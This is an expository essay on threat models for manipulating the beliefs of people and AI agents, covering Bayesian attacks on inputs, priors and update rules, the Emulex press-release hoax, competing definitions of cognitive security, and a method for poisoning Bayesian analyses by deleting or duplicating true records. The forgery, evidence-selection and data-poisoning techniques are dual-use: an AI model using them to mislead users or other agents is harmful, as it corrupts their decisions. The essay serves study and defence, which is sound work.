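# Threat models for manipulating the beliefs of humans and AI agents

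## Beliefs, updating and threat models

Cognitive security is the protection of people and AI agents from hostile or unwanted influence on how they form beliefs and make decisions. Most descriptions of it come from military writing and concern human minds, according to *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026). But the same questions arise for AI agents, which are language models (programs trained to produce text) that can also search files, run other programs and send messages.

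Ordinary computer security protects the machines and channels that carry information. Even when it succeeds completely, the recipient can end up believing something false. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that handles alerts about possible break-ins to a company's network. If the logs label real intrusions as false alarms, the agent that sorts the alerts may start confidently suppressing genuine ones, even though every tool works as designed.

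To describe this kind of attack, we need a measure of belief and an account of how belief should change when evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule provides both.

### Bayes' rule and the insolvent supplier

Bayesian philosophers treat belief as a degree of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* expresses 80% confidence in a claim as a degree of belief of 0.8. The prior is a person's confidence in the claim before seeing a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is their confidence afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true.

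For a claim H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The same formula holds for the claim that H is false. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of that evidence if the claim is false.

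Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent, human or software, thinks a supplier is 20% likely to be insolvent. The odds of insolvency are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The agent then receives a credit report that is four times as likely if the supplier is insolvent as if it is solvent. The new odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

Each further report updates the belief by multiplication in the same way. The posterior after one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes for scientific experiments. Multiplying assumes that the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the supplier is insolvent, one report's content gives no further information about another's.

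### Inputs, prior and update rule

An attacker who wants the agent to believe the supplier is insolvent can influence that belief at several points, called attack surfaces. The most obvious is the agent's inputs. If the attacker forges two more reports like the first, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, and the agent is 94% sure. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong ratio. A ratio of four is right for an honest credit agency, but a forger sends the same report whether the supplier is sound or not. A report known to be forged therefore has a ratio of one, which leaves the odds unchanged.

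An agent can allow for this in advance, but it then has to discount genuine reports as well. Suppose honest agencies issue such a report on 80% of insolvent suppliers and 20% of sound ones, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a forger is at work who would send one whether or not the supplier is insolvent. The two likelihoods become 90% and 60%, their ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and a single report raises the agent's probability that the supplier is insolvent from 20% to only 27%.

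The attacker could instead change the prior. If the attacker has already raised the agent's starting belief to 50%, the one genuine report takes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and the belief to 80%. This kind of tampering is hard for the agent to detect. A standard check on degrees of belief is coherence: an agent that is 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its opposite fails, because it will pay $105 for a pair of bets that can only return $100. A prior of 50% for insolvency and 50% for solvency passes, as does one of 20% and 80%, so the check would not reveal a change from one to the other. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. An attacker with enough control could even push the prior to zero, after which no report, however strong, would raise it.

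Finally, an attacker can target the update rule, the procedure that turns a prior and new evidence into a posterior, including the weight it gives each source. The attacker could leave the prior at 20% and the single report genuine, but make the agent treat that report as sixteen times more likely under insolvency than under solvency. The posterior odds are then 0.25 × 16 = 4, and the belief is again 80%.

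The final belief therefore does not reveal whether the attacker altered the prior, the evidence or the updating rule. Forging one extra report, rather than the two in the example above, would also have produced 80%. Further tests can distinguish the cases. Given a second genuine report, the agent with the altered prior goes to 94%, while the agent with the altered rule goes to 98%. When asked about another supplier, the first agent reasons normally and the second overreacts again. Timing matters too, because the posterior from one update becomes the prior for the next. If the agent reads and stores a forged report on Monday, it starts Tuesday with a corrupted prior.

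Some software agents carry out this arithmetic explicitly. In one version of the forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model estimates the likelihoods and a formula combines them with the prior. The designers hide the running probability from the model while it judges new evidence, so that the prior does not influence its likelihood estimates. They can also weaken each likelihood by raising it to a power below one. With a power of one half, the three credit reports would bring the purchasing agent to 67% instead of 94%. This defence also weakens honest evidence, so the single honest report would bring the agent to 33% instead of 50%.

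### Exploiting a rule and rewriting it

Attacks on the update rule come in two forms with different consequences. An attacker may find a flaw that is already there. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) gives a formula for confirmation bias in a computer intruder whom a defender is trying to mislead:

new belief = λ × old belief + (1 − λ) × Bayesian posterior

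Here λ runs from 0, for no bias, to 1, for an agent that never changes its beliefs. Suppose a purchasing agent with λ = 0.5 is 80% confident in a claim, then receives a truthful denial that would bring an unbiased reasoner down to 20%. The biased agent drops only to 50%. Someone who knows about the bias therefore gains by making their claim before the denial arrives, and doesn't need to change how the agent reasons.

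The attacker may instead install a new updating rule. Teaching someone to distrust every expert sets the likelihood ratio of all expert testimony to one, or below one if they learn to treat an expert's claim as evidence against it. The damage extends to questions the attacker never considered, and experts cannot correct it because the new rule discounts their testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes gaslighting, a related tactic, as tricking people into misjudging the reliability of their own judgement, often so that they will rely on the manipulator's. Removing a forged report and recomputing is enough to restore an agent whose rule was not altered, even if that rule was already flawed, but an agent with a rewritten rule will make errors again on clean evidence.

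### What a belief is in a language model

All of this assumes that the target has beliefs, which is uncontroversial for people but requires a definition for language models. It is useful to define a belief operationally, as a stored or expressed commitment that guides the system's later answers and actions. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses a definition of this kind and explicitly does not claim that models have human-like beliefs. In its design, each belief is a record containing a strength, an uncertainty, an evidence trail, and scores for the source's reliability and the belief's vulnerability to manipulation.

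Researchers can test whether models without such records behave as if they had beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used some of the answers to infer one number per case, the supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put the withheld answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The probabilities that capable models stated were fairly good measures of the inferred belief, which matters here because many experiments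 on changing a model's mind rely on stated confidence.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, hold that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual techniques for measuring them may not work even if they exist. Smolin and Wilder's result concerns the narrower question of whether describing models as having beliefs helps predict their behaviour, which is most of what one needs to know to study attacks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a higher bar for calling a representation inside a model belief-like, with four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An attacker cares about use, meaning whether the model acts on the representation.

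Stated confidence also doesn't show how resistant a belief is to change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) assesses a belief's stability by how well a model's support for it holds up when the model considers it alongside its other commitments. Among beliefs held with equal confidence, the less stable ones moved more under challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of 12 models and three subject areas. Two agents that are both 80% confident in a claim may therefore need very different amounts of pressure to change their minds.

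Neither people nor AI models follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that both end up close to the posterior implied by their own priors and likelihoods, but with significant deviations. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally break the rule unless they can reason at length and run code. The rule is still a good standard for judging where the evidence should have led. But a target can depart from it without having been attacked, and can be manipulated while following it perfectly, as the purchasing agent was with forged reports.

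### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's mind through communication, fairly or unfairly. A competitor who shows the purchasing agent the supplier's audited accounts, debts included, is persuading it fairly.

Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, so a forged report that nobody believes is only attempted deception. It doesn't require a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* includes deception by true remarks that imply a falsehood, by deliberate silence, and by actions such as Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Suppose the competitor truthfully mentions that the supplier's finance director left last week, but omits that she had reached retirement age. If the agent wrongly concludes that the supplier is failing, the competitor has deceived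 it. AI agents can be misled by true statements in practice. All 14 models tested in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) accepted rumours that no single true fragment established.

Manipulation is harder to define, but it is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits the target's reasoning. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that responds to a user's doubts about a risky investment by saying that visionary leaders see such risk as the cost of entry. The remark works by tying the risk to the user's self-image, and it gives the user no new information about the investment.

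Philosophers have tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure short of coercion, but each definition has counterexamples. Trickery, for instance, doesn't cover a teenager who openly nags for a phone, or peer pressure that works without planting a false belief. Some writers conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists. Engineers need a test they can use before the dispute is settled, and Li and colleagues count influence as manipulation when it causes a large change of belief with little verified evidence and is aimed at a point where the target is vulnerable. This test would catch the visionary-leader remark but would probably miss the one about the finance director, because the evidence for that one can be verified.

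### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what needs protection, who attacks it, what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what counts as success. Without one, a claim that a defence works has no definite meaning. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) notes that any system can withstand an adversary that observes and corrupts nothing, and that none can withstand an omnipotent one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, adds that a threat model makes such a claim falsifiable because it determines which experiments would refute it.

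One kind of threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) starts instead from the data worth protecting. Finer distinctions are useful for modeling attacks on belief.

| Part | What it specifies | The supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The belief or decision that needs protection | The agent's estimate of insolvency, and the contract that hangs on it |
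| Attacker | Who wants to change it | A rival supplier |
| Goal | The change the attacker wants | The agent cancels the contract |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the target | Which credit agencies the agent reads, and how it weighs them |
| Access | The inputs, priors or rules within reach | The inbox for reports, but no stored records or instructions |
| Budget | How much the attacker can spend or alter | Two forged reports |
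| Detectability | How much the attack may show | The forgeries must pass a check of the sender's address |
| Test of success | The measurable result that counts | The estimate passes 75%, where the agent cancels |

The entries depend on one another. If the threshold is 75%, the genuine report and one forgery are enough, and a second forgery only increases the chance of discovery. If the agent starts with a belief of 2%, even using both forgeries fails, because the three reports together raise that belief only to 57%.

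The attacker's budget is the hardest part to carry over from older work. Researchers who study doctored images can set an exact limit by capping the change to each pixel. False beliefs have no natural unit, so researchers have to choose one, such as the number of documents, messages or accounts the attacker controls. Access also depends on timing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks during a model's training from attacks on the finished system in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the terms used here, attacks during training can alter the prior or the update rule, while attacks on the finished system mostly arrive as inputs.

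Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is an old principle of cryptography. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. For example, the secret could be a fresh random choice of which credit reports to confirm by telephone, but not a fixed list of trusted agencies, because a patient outsider could infer the list from the agent's reactions.

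They also insist on testing against attackers who adapt to the defence. Random testing is a poor substitute because an attacker searches for rare failures that random trials would probably miss. A system that fails once in a billion inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of showing that failure in a million random trials. If the purchasing agent learns to discard reports with identical wording, a fair test has to include a forger who rewrites each one.

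## The Emulex hoax and the meaning of cognitive security

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, did to stock-market investors roughly what the rival supplier does to the purchasing agent, using only one forged document. He had bet that shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, would fall. According to the complaint that the SEC (2000), the US securities regulator, filed six days after the hoax, Jakob sold short 3,000 shares on 17 and 18 August at an average of $80. That is, he sold borrowed shares and hoped to buy them back for less. By 24 August the price had passed $113, and he was facing a loss of more than $97,000.

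Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases. That evening, he emailed Internet Wire from a computer at his college, using an alias and posing as a representative of Emulex, and told it to issue the attached press release. The release falsely stated that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that its chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate a profit as a loss. Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 the next morning, and at 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, reducing Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading in the stock at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false.

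Just before the halt, Jakob bought back the shares he owed, at a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 more, which he sold the following Monday for a further profit of $186,000. In December he pleaded guilty to two counts of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million, about 450 times what he made. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), and a civil court ordered him to hand over about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, plus a penalty of $102,642.

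Every computer involved worked as intended. The email arrived, the wire service published the story, the news services passed it on, and Nasdaq matched buyers with sellers at the prices they offered. Jakob changed only what traders believed about Emulex, through the information they received. Their reasoning wasn't obviously bad, since companies do announce resignations and restatements through such services, and a trader who telephones the company first sells after everyone else.

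The timing suggests that the source mattered as much as the content. Emulex had closed at about $113 the day before, and 43 minutes after Internet Wire issued the release, the price was still $103.94. The price then fell $61 in the 16 minutes after the headline. The headline reached more people, but it may also have been mistaken for confirmation. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) notes that several news services redistributed the release without checking it.

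Some of the selling didn't require the seller to believe the release. Schneier reports in *Semantic Attacks* (2000) that the people who lost the most had preprogrammed sell orders, which typically execute once the price drops to a set level. Other people's false beliefs had lowered the price enough to trigger those orders.

The shares closed that day at $105.75, slightly above their price before the headline. Traders had corrected their beliefs within hours, but anyone who had sold at $43 had still lost money. Jakob needed the price to be low for only a few minutes, so a lie that would be exposed by lunchtime was enough.

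### From semantic attacks to cognitive hacking

In 1995, five years before the hoax, the defence analyst Libicki described similar attacks on machines in *What Is Information Warfare?*. He contrasted ordinary hacking, which makes systems fail, with a "semantic attack", in which a system runs normally, and appears to, but gives answers "at variance with reality". His examples include a nuclear plant that shuts down because someone has fooled its sensors into detecting an earthquake, and a medical server that uses doctors' reports to keep recalculating which drugs work, when an attacker has invented some of the reports. Libicki was not very worried, because few such servers existed and he expected digital signatures and human oversight to be ready by the time they became common.

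After the Emulex hoax, Schneier, a security specialist, adopted Libicki's term but applied it to attacks on people rather than machines. He placed semantic attacks third in a series, after physical attacks on computers and wires and "syntactic" attacks on software. He also disagreed with Libicki about the remedy, arguing that signatures and authentication would not be enough because people tend to believe what they read and seldom check it. Libicki has the stronger argument in the Emulex case, since a signature check on email from the company would have stopped Jakob. Schneier is right about the wider class of attacks, because a signature proves who sent a message but does nothing about a genuine sender who lies.

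*Cognitive hacking: a battle for the mind*, a magazine article from August 2002 that opens with the Emulex hoax, introduced the term "cognitive hacking". In their longer treatment, Cybenko and colleagues define it as an attack on a computer or information system that succeeds only by changing users' perceptions and thereby their behaviour. They contrast it with an autonomous attack, such as exploiting a flaw in a web server to gain control of it, which works without a user doing anything. Tricking an employee into revealing a password is a separate case, because the deception is only a means of gaining access to the machine.

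Their formal definition fits their main example badly. It refers to "gaining access to, or breaking into" a computer system, and Jakob broke into nothing. They include him by treating the whole web as the system and counting any activity on it that violates the norms of communication or commerce, such as fraud or propaganda. The definition therefore depends on norms, and they concede that it is hard to distinguish advertising, which they exclude, from posting false news to move a share price. They add that education also manages people's perceptions.

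A companion workshop paper, *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, models what a false belief can cost. A gambler bets repeatedly on races between two horses, which stand for "Emulex rises" and "Emulex falls". The average growth rate of the gambler's money is

W = p log(p × o₁) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) × o₂)

where p is the probability that the first horse wins, and o₁ and o₂ are what each horse pays per dollar staked. The formula assumes that the gambler stakes on each horse a share of the money equal to its chance of winning, which is the best long-run strategy. The attacker's aim is to make W look larger than it is, by tampering with whichever variable moves it most.

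Suppose both horses really have an even chance and both pay double. Then W is zero and there is no reason to play. If a forger convinces the gambler that one horse has a 90% chance, the gambler splits the stake 90 to 10 and expects the money to grow by about 44% a race. Over many races it actually shrinks by 40% a race. The gambler's only error is the false value of p. A smaller lie would have had little effect, since at 55% the game appears to offer growth of just half a percent a race. If traders reason at all like this gambler, Jakob was wise to claim all in one morning that the chief executive had resigned, the profits had vanished and the regulator had stepped in.

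The same paper proposes two defences for someone who has only one source. The first is to authenticate the source, and the second is to compare what it reports with its history and hesitate when the gap is large. The second would have flagged the Emulex release, but it would also flag the genuine collapse of a company, which is the news a trader most needs to act on.

### Waltzman's testimony and an unrelated meaning

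In 2017, Rand Waltzman of the RAND Corporation argued in testimony to the US Senate that cybersecurity is no help against mass manipulation (*Senate Hearing 115-426*). He used the term "cognitive security" for the different approach and technologies that he thought the problem required.

His cases differ in how much ordinary hacking they involved. In April 2013 a group hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The stock market lost and regained about $136 billion in value within roughly five minutes. Better account security would have prevented the hijacking. In India later that year, someone posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption that identified the victims as Hindu and the mob as Muslim. The video was real but did not come from India. It took 13,000 troops to put down the violence that followed. This attacker needed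 no technical skill, and no password or signature check would have detected the false caption.

Waltzman's third case involved no false belief. In December 2011, Russian opposition groups planned to use the Twitter hashtag Triumfalnaya, the name of a square, to organise a demonstration. Government supporters flooded the hashtag with automatically generated rubbish at ten tweets a second, and people could no longer find the instructions. Twitter did not step in because the flood didn't break its terms of service. Waltzman called this a cognitive denial-of-service attack, after attacks that overload a server with meaningless requests until it stops working.

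"Cognitive security" also has an unrelated meaning in computer security, where it usually refers to AI tools, modelled on human thinking, that detect threats to a network (*What is Cognitive Security?*). *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 definition of this kind by Andrade and Yoo. "Cognitive" describes the tool in that usage, whereas Waltzman uses it to describe what needs protecting. Such a tool would not have detected an intruder on Internet Wire's network on the morning of 25 August, because nobody had broken in.

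### Four definitions and a smoking film

Researchers who use the term in Waltzman's sense agree that Jakob's release was an attack, but their definitions lead to different conclusions about less obvious cases. Suppose a health ministry broadcasts a film in which a dying smoker says goodbye to her children. Every statement in it is true, and the makers chose the scene because it frightens people.

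In *Cognitive Security*, Ask and colleagues (2025) define cognitive security as having "trusted boundaries" that keep every kind of unauthorised influence or access away from "cognitive assets". These assets include human minds, AI systems and the decision-making structures of organisations. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* covers only people, and measures how far they rely on "constructive, veridical information" to reach judgements and decisions that match the truth. Some AI safety researchers use the term to mean people's ability to stay in control of what they believe and do. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, defines it as protecting human cognitive processes from "hazardous influence".

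| Definition | What makes influence an attack | The smoking film | The flooded hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and colleagues | Nobody entitled to authorise it did so | Unclear: the ministry approved it, the viewer did not | An attack, if the protesters do the authorising |
| *Behavioral Outcomes* | It disrupts the use of good information | Not an attack if it helps viewers judge the risk | An attack |
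| Control over beliefs and actions | The target loses control | Depends on whether viewers can weigh it or avoid it | An attack, since the protesters cannot act on their plan |
| The ICLR paper | The influence is hazardous | Not an attack, if it saves lives | An attack to the protesters, a precaution to the government |

The truth-aligned definition is the easiest to turn into an experiment. Suppose a smoker estimates her risk of a fatal disease at 5% when the correct figure is 15%. A film that raises her estimate to 14% makes her more secure, while one that raises it to 60% makes her less secure, even though everything in it is true. The word "constructive" is meant to exclude cases like the second film, where someone uses truths to mislead.

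But the film might leave her estimate at 5% and make the prospect of dying feel much worse. *Behavioral Outcomes* counts strategic changes to how people value outcomes as a possible means of attack. In its simulations, such a change alters a person's answer but not their underlying judgement. There is no true figure for how much a smoker ought to dread an early death, so we can't use alignment with the truth to decide whether the film-makers manipulated her. Still, a definition that ignored values would miss a lot, because beliefs alone don't determine behaviour. Allred and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose to share 16% of the headlines they had identified as false.

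Judging influence by its hazards avoids this puzzle but has a serious flaw, because it considers only results. A ministry could lie about smoking and pass the test if the lie made people healthier, while an honest report of a bank's insolvency might fail because it started a panic. The control definition does consider the means, but nobody fully controls their own beliefs, which parents, friends and advertisers all shape. A workable version would need a narrower test, such as whether the viewer can notice how the film is influencing her, think it over and turn it off. A broadcast would probably pass, but the same film might fail if it were sent to her phone whenever she seemed anxious.

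### Where the comparison with computers breaks down

The term "unauthorised", which Ask and colleagues use, comes from computer security, where it has a clear meaning. Cybenko and colleagues trace the usual definition of security to Carl Landwehr, who in 1981 listed three threats to information in a computer: unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding. The corresponding goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Landwehr warned that without a precise definition of security "it is meaningless to ask whether a particular computer system is secure". A computer's owner can supply that definition by listing who may do what and specifying how the system should behave.

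A mind has no such list and would be worse off with one. A bank lets only certain clerks change an account balance, but a stranger who shouts that the building is on fire should change what you believe immediately. A person also cannot inspect a message safely before letting it in, because they have to understand a claim to judge it. Allred and colleagues review evidence that people also lean towards believing incoming information. A mind could achieve complete write protection only by holding priors of zero or one, which is dogmatism. *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* describes a state in which unwanted malign influence cannot alter human cognition, but it is hard to see how anyone in that state could still learn from strangers.

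The second missing piece is a correct copy to restore from. After a break-in, an administrator can restore a database from a backup. The Emulex hoax came unusually close to this because the company knew for certain whether its chief executive had resigned, and the share price recovered the same day. In most disputes over belief, no party has such certain knowledge. Even when the truth is available, a correction may not restore people's earlier beliefs, because false information goes on affecting their judgements after they learn that it was false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Returning all of a person's beliefs to yesterday's state would also delete whatever they had rightly learned since.

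This makes it harder to copy the institutions of computer security. In a newspaper opinion piece, Ginis and Klein call for an initiative to protect cognitive security, modelled on a coalition that protects software from AI-driven threats. Members of a software coalition can usually agree on what counts as a bug, but members of a coalition for beliefs would agree about forged press releases and disagree about the smoking film.

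Availability carries over to cognitive security better than Landwehr's other two concerns. The demonstrators lost their instructions, as they would have if Twitter had crashed. The servers were running and the messages were still there, but the demonstrators didn't have enough time and attention to find them. One could test a defence against this by measuring how often readers still find the message they want as junk messages increase, which doesn't require deciding what anyone ought to believe.

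Confidentiality carries over in part. An attacker who knows what people believe and whom they trust can choose a better lie, and Waltzman told the U.S. Senate hearing that adversaries could watch American reactions to their messages in real time and adjust the messages. Keeping one's beliefs private therefore deprives the attacker of useful information. But people who want advice or an argument have to reveal some of what they think.

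Integrity applies to beliefs less well than the other security properties do. For a file, it means that nobody has changed the contents without permission, and software can check this by comparing short codes computed from the file at different times. Internet Wire issued the release exactly as Jakob had attached it, so this check would have confirmed that the false release was unaltered. A belief ought to change when good evidence arrives, so protecting its integrity means making sure that the size of each change fits the strength of the evidence and the reliability of the source. In the supplier example, that meant using the right likelihood ratio, which an outsider can verify only by knowing how often such reports are forged.

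Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, tries to fill the gap for AI systems by adding two goals to the original three: trust, meaning that someone validates the claims a system relies on and produces, and autonomy, meaning that people keep their own power to decide. These goals identify what was missing, but validating claims requires an independent way of telling which are true, and there is still no correct copy to check them against. Aydin's experiments also suggest that the same defense can affect AI models differently, whereas one software patch repairs every copy of a program. Prompts that told AI models to verify information had no measurable effect on some models' acceptance of planted falsehoods and increased other models' errors by as much as 135%.

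### Objections to the security framing

The field's military slant is open to objection. EUISS (2025), from the European Union's security research institute, starts from NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, and Al-Rodhan's *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground* discusses the human mind as a field of conflict. This framing fits the Emulex hoax poorly, since the attacker was a student with a losing trade. Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (2026) objects that the single label "cognitive warfare" hides the different mental processes that different kinds of influence exploit, and argues for protecting people's decision-making before an attack instead of reacting afterwards. Describing influence as war also implies that the attacks work, but Allred and colleagues report a continuing dispute over whether they are effective at scale, since false and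 misleading material may be a small part of what people read and watch.

Defenders of the military framing can reply that states do run such campaigns, and Waltzman devoted much of his written testimony to Russia's. But he proposed a civilian institution, a nonprofit and nonpartisan research centre outside government. His plan for countering Russian propaganda, though, included a discreet role for US special forces.

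Companies hire specialists to break into their computers and report the weaknesses, and K. Melton, a security researcher, would like to do something similar for human perception. Melton's essay *Intro to Reality Pentesting* divides the mind and its surroundings into five layers, including a "NeuroCompiler" that interprets sensations before a person is aware of them and a "Mind Kernel" that stores beliefs, memories and identity. Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, calls the scheme compelling. Several commenters on his post distrusted the comparison of brains with computers, and one pointed out that Melton is not a neurologist. The scheme may still be useful for sorting attacks, since the smoking film and a forged earnings report plausibly work at different layers, but it doesn't supply the missing specification of what the stored beliefs should be.

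Another of Schneier's readers raised the consent paradox, in which finding and fixing weaknesses in people's minds can itself become manipulation. A company that orders a break-in test has agreed to it and can undo the damage. But a person can't agree to a particular lie without knowing it is coming, which makes the test unrealistic. *Reality pentesting* (Braverman, 2026) quotes a passage in which Melton accepts that there are problems of this sort to solve first.

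Researchers can partly work around this problem. Volunteers can agree in advance to some unspecified deception and hear the truth afterwards, although the continued influence effect means that the explanation may not fully undo the deception's effect. Researchers can also remove an influence instead of adding one, for example by paying people to stay off a social network for a month. Another option is to experiment on simulated people, but a simulator good enough to reveal what would mislead someone is also useful for misleading them.

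The charge of paternalism applies most directly to the truth-aligned definition, which seems to let whoever knows the truth manage everyone else's access to it. The definition partly answers this charge by measuring how well people use good information as well as how well they resist bad information. A person whom a censor has shielded from all controversy, or who has learned to believe nothing, therefore scores badly. A benevolent lie doesn't count as improving cognitive security either, because it moves a person towards the truth without their using true information. Somebody still has to decide what is true, which is easy for an invented press release but contentious for a political claim.

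Under Ask and colleagues' definition, the same problem becomes who decides which influence is unauthorised. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026) favours protecting independent thought as a matter of national security, but concedes that treating the mind as critical infrastructure risks excessive state monitoring and lets companies capture the standards. Letting each person decide is more attractive, but people can't approve every message before they have taken it in, and a victim of gaslighting may willingly authorise the manipulator.

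The most practical reply is to regulate senders' conduct without judging which conclusions are right. Internet Wire could have stopped Jakob with one telephone call to Emulex, without assessing what the shares were worth. A rule that the smoking film must name its sponsor similarly tells viewers whose message they are seeing and lets them judge it for themselves. Such rules cover forgery and impersonation, but not a sender who gives a real name and tells only the truths that suit their purpose.

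## Changing a conclusion by selecting true evidence

Selecting which true evidence someone sees can change their belief as much as forging evidence can. Suppose the purchasing agent, still 20% confident that the supplier is insolvent, is due to receive ten true reports on how the supplier has paid its bills. Five describe late payments, each twice as likely if the supplier is insolvent, and five describe prompt payments, each half as likely. These cancel out, so seeing all ten would leave the agent at 20%. But if a rival removes three of the prompt-payment reports before the agent sees them, the remaining seven multiply the agent's odds of insolvency by 8, from 0.25 to 2, and the agent becomes 67% confident.

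Everything the agent read was true, its prior was sound and it applied Bayes' rule correctly. Its error was to assume that the reports would have reached it whatever they contained. The rival attacked the agent's inputs by selecting which reports it saw. Leaving all ten reports in place and changing how the agent interprets them would be a separate kind of attack. How far selection can move a belief depends on whether the target knows that someone is selecting.

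### Deleting and duplicating observations

An attacker can also change the conclusion of a statistical analysis by selecting which true data it includes. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes how to do this to a Bayesian who doesn't suspect an adversary, by deleting or repeating observations. This is a form of data poisoning, a term that also covers tampering with the text used to train language models.

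The attacker gives each observation in a data set a weight. A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 leaves it alone and 2 adds a second copy. From the altered data, the target calculates the weighted posterior:

π_w(θ | X) ∝ π(θ) × p(X₁ | θ)^w₁ × p(X₂ | θ)^w₂ × … × p(Xₙ | θ)^wₙ

Here θ is the unknown quantity (such as the effect of a loan on profits), π(θ) is the prior, and p(Xᵢ | θ) is the likelihood of observation i. ∝ means equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. A weight of 0 turns an observation's likelihood into 1, so the observation has no effect, and a weight of 2 squares the likelihood. In the supplier example, deleting a prompt payment and duplicating a late one have the same effect, because each doubles the odds of insolvency.

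Duplicating a record is less honest than deleting one because, although the copied record is true, the data set then implies that a second business had exactly the same results. Deleting a record creates no such falsehood, and deletions alone can be enough for an attacker.

The attacker also chooses a target posterior (the beliefs they want the victim to end up with) and a budget (the maximum number of deletions and extra copies they can risk). They then look for the weights within that budget that bring the victim's posterior closest to the target. Carreau and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

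An attacker can't feasibly try every combination, since there are about 10⁶⁶ ways to delete 20 records from a set of 16,560. The attacker can instead compare how well each observation fits the victim's present beliefs, on average, with how well it fits the desired ones. Observations that fit the present beliefs better are candidates for deletion, and those that fit the desired beliefs better are candidates for duplication. After each change, the attacker recalculates the posterior and ranks the observations again.

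Carreau and colleagues tried this on data from a trial in Mexico that randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to an offer of microcredit or to a control group. On the original data, the estimated average effect on profit was −4.71, with a standard deviation of 6.02. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true effect according to the analysis, included zero, so the trial gave a policymaker no good reason to expand the programme. After they made 20 deletions and duplications, equal to 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who relied on the altered data would probably conclude that microcredit raises profits.

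So few records could change the result this much because some of them were extreme. If the two groups were about equal in size, each of the 20 changes had to shift the difference between them by an average of 0.55, which requires a business with a profit about 4,500 away from its group's mean. The reported uncertainty implies that the typical spread of profits was about 390. The analysis assumed that profits follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, values more than ten times the typical spread from the mean are practically impossible, and each one that does occur can shift the estimate a lot. The attack therefore partly exploited a poor model of the data, and an analysis that allowed for occasional extreme values would probably have been harder to change.

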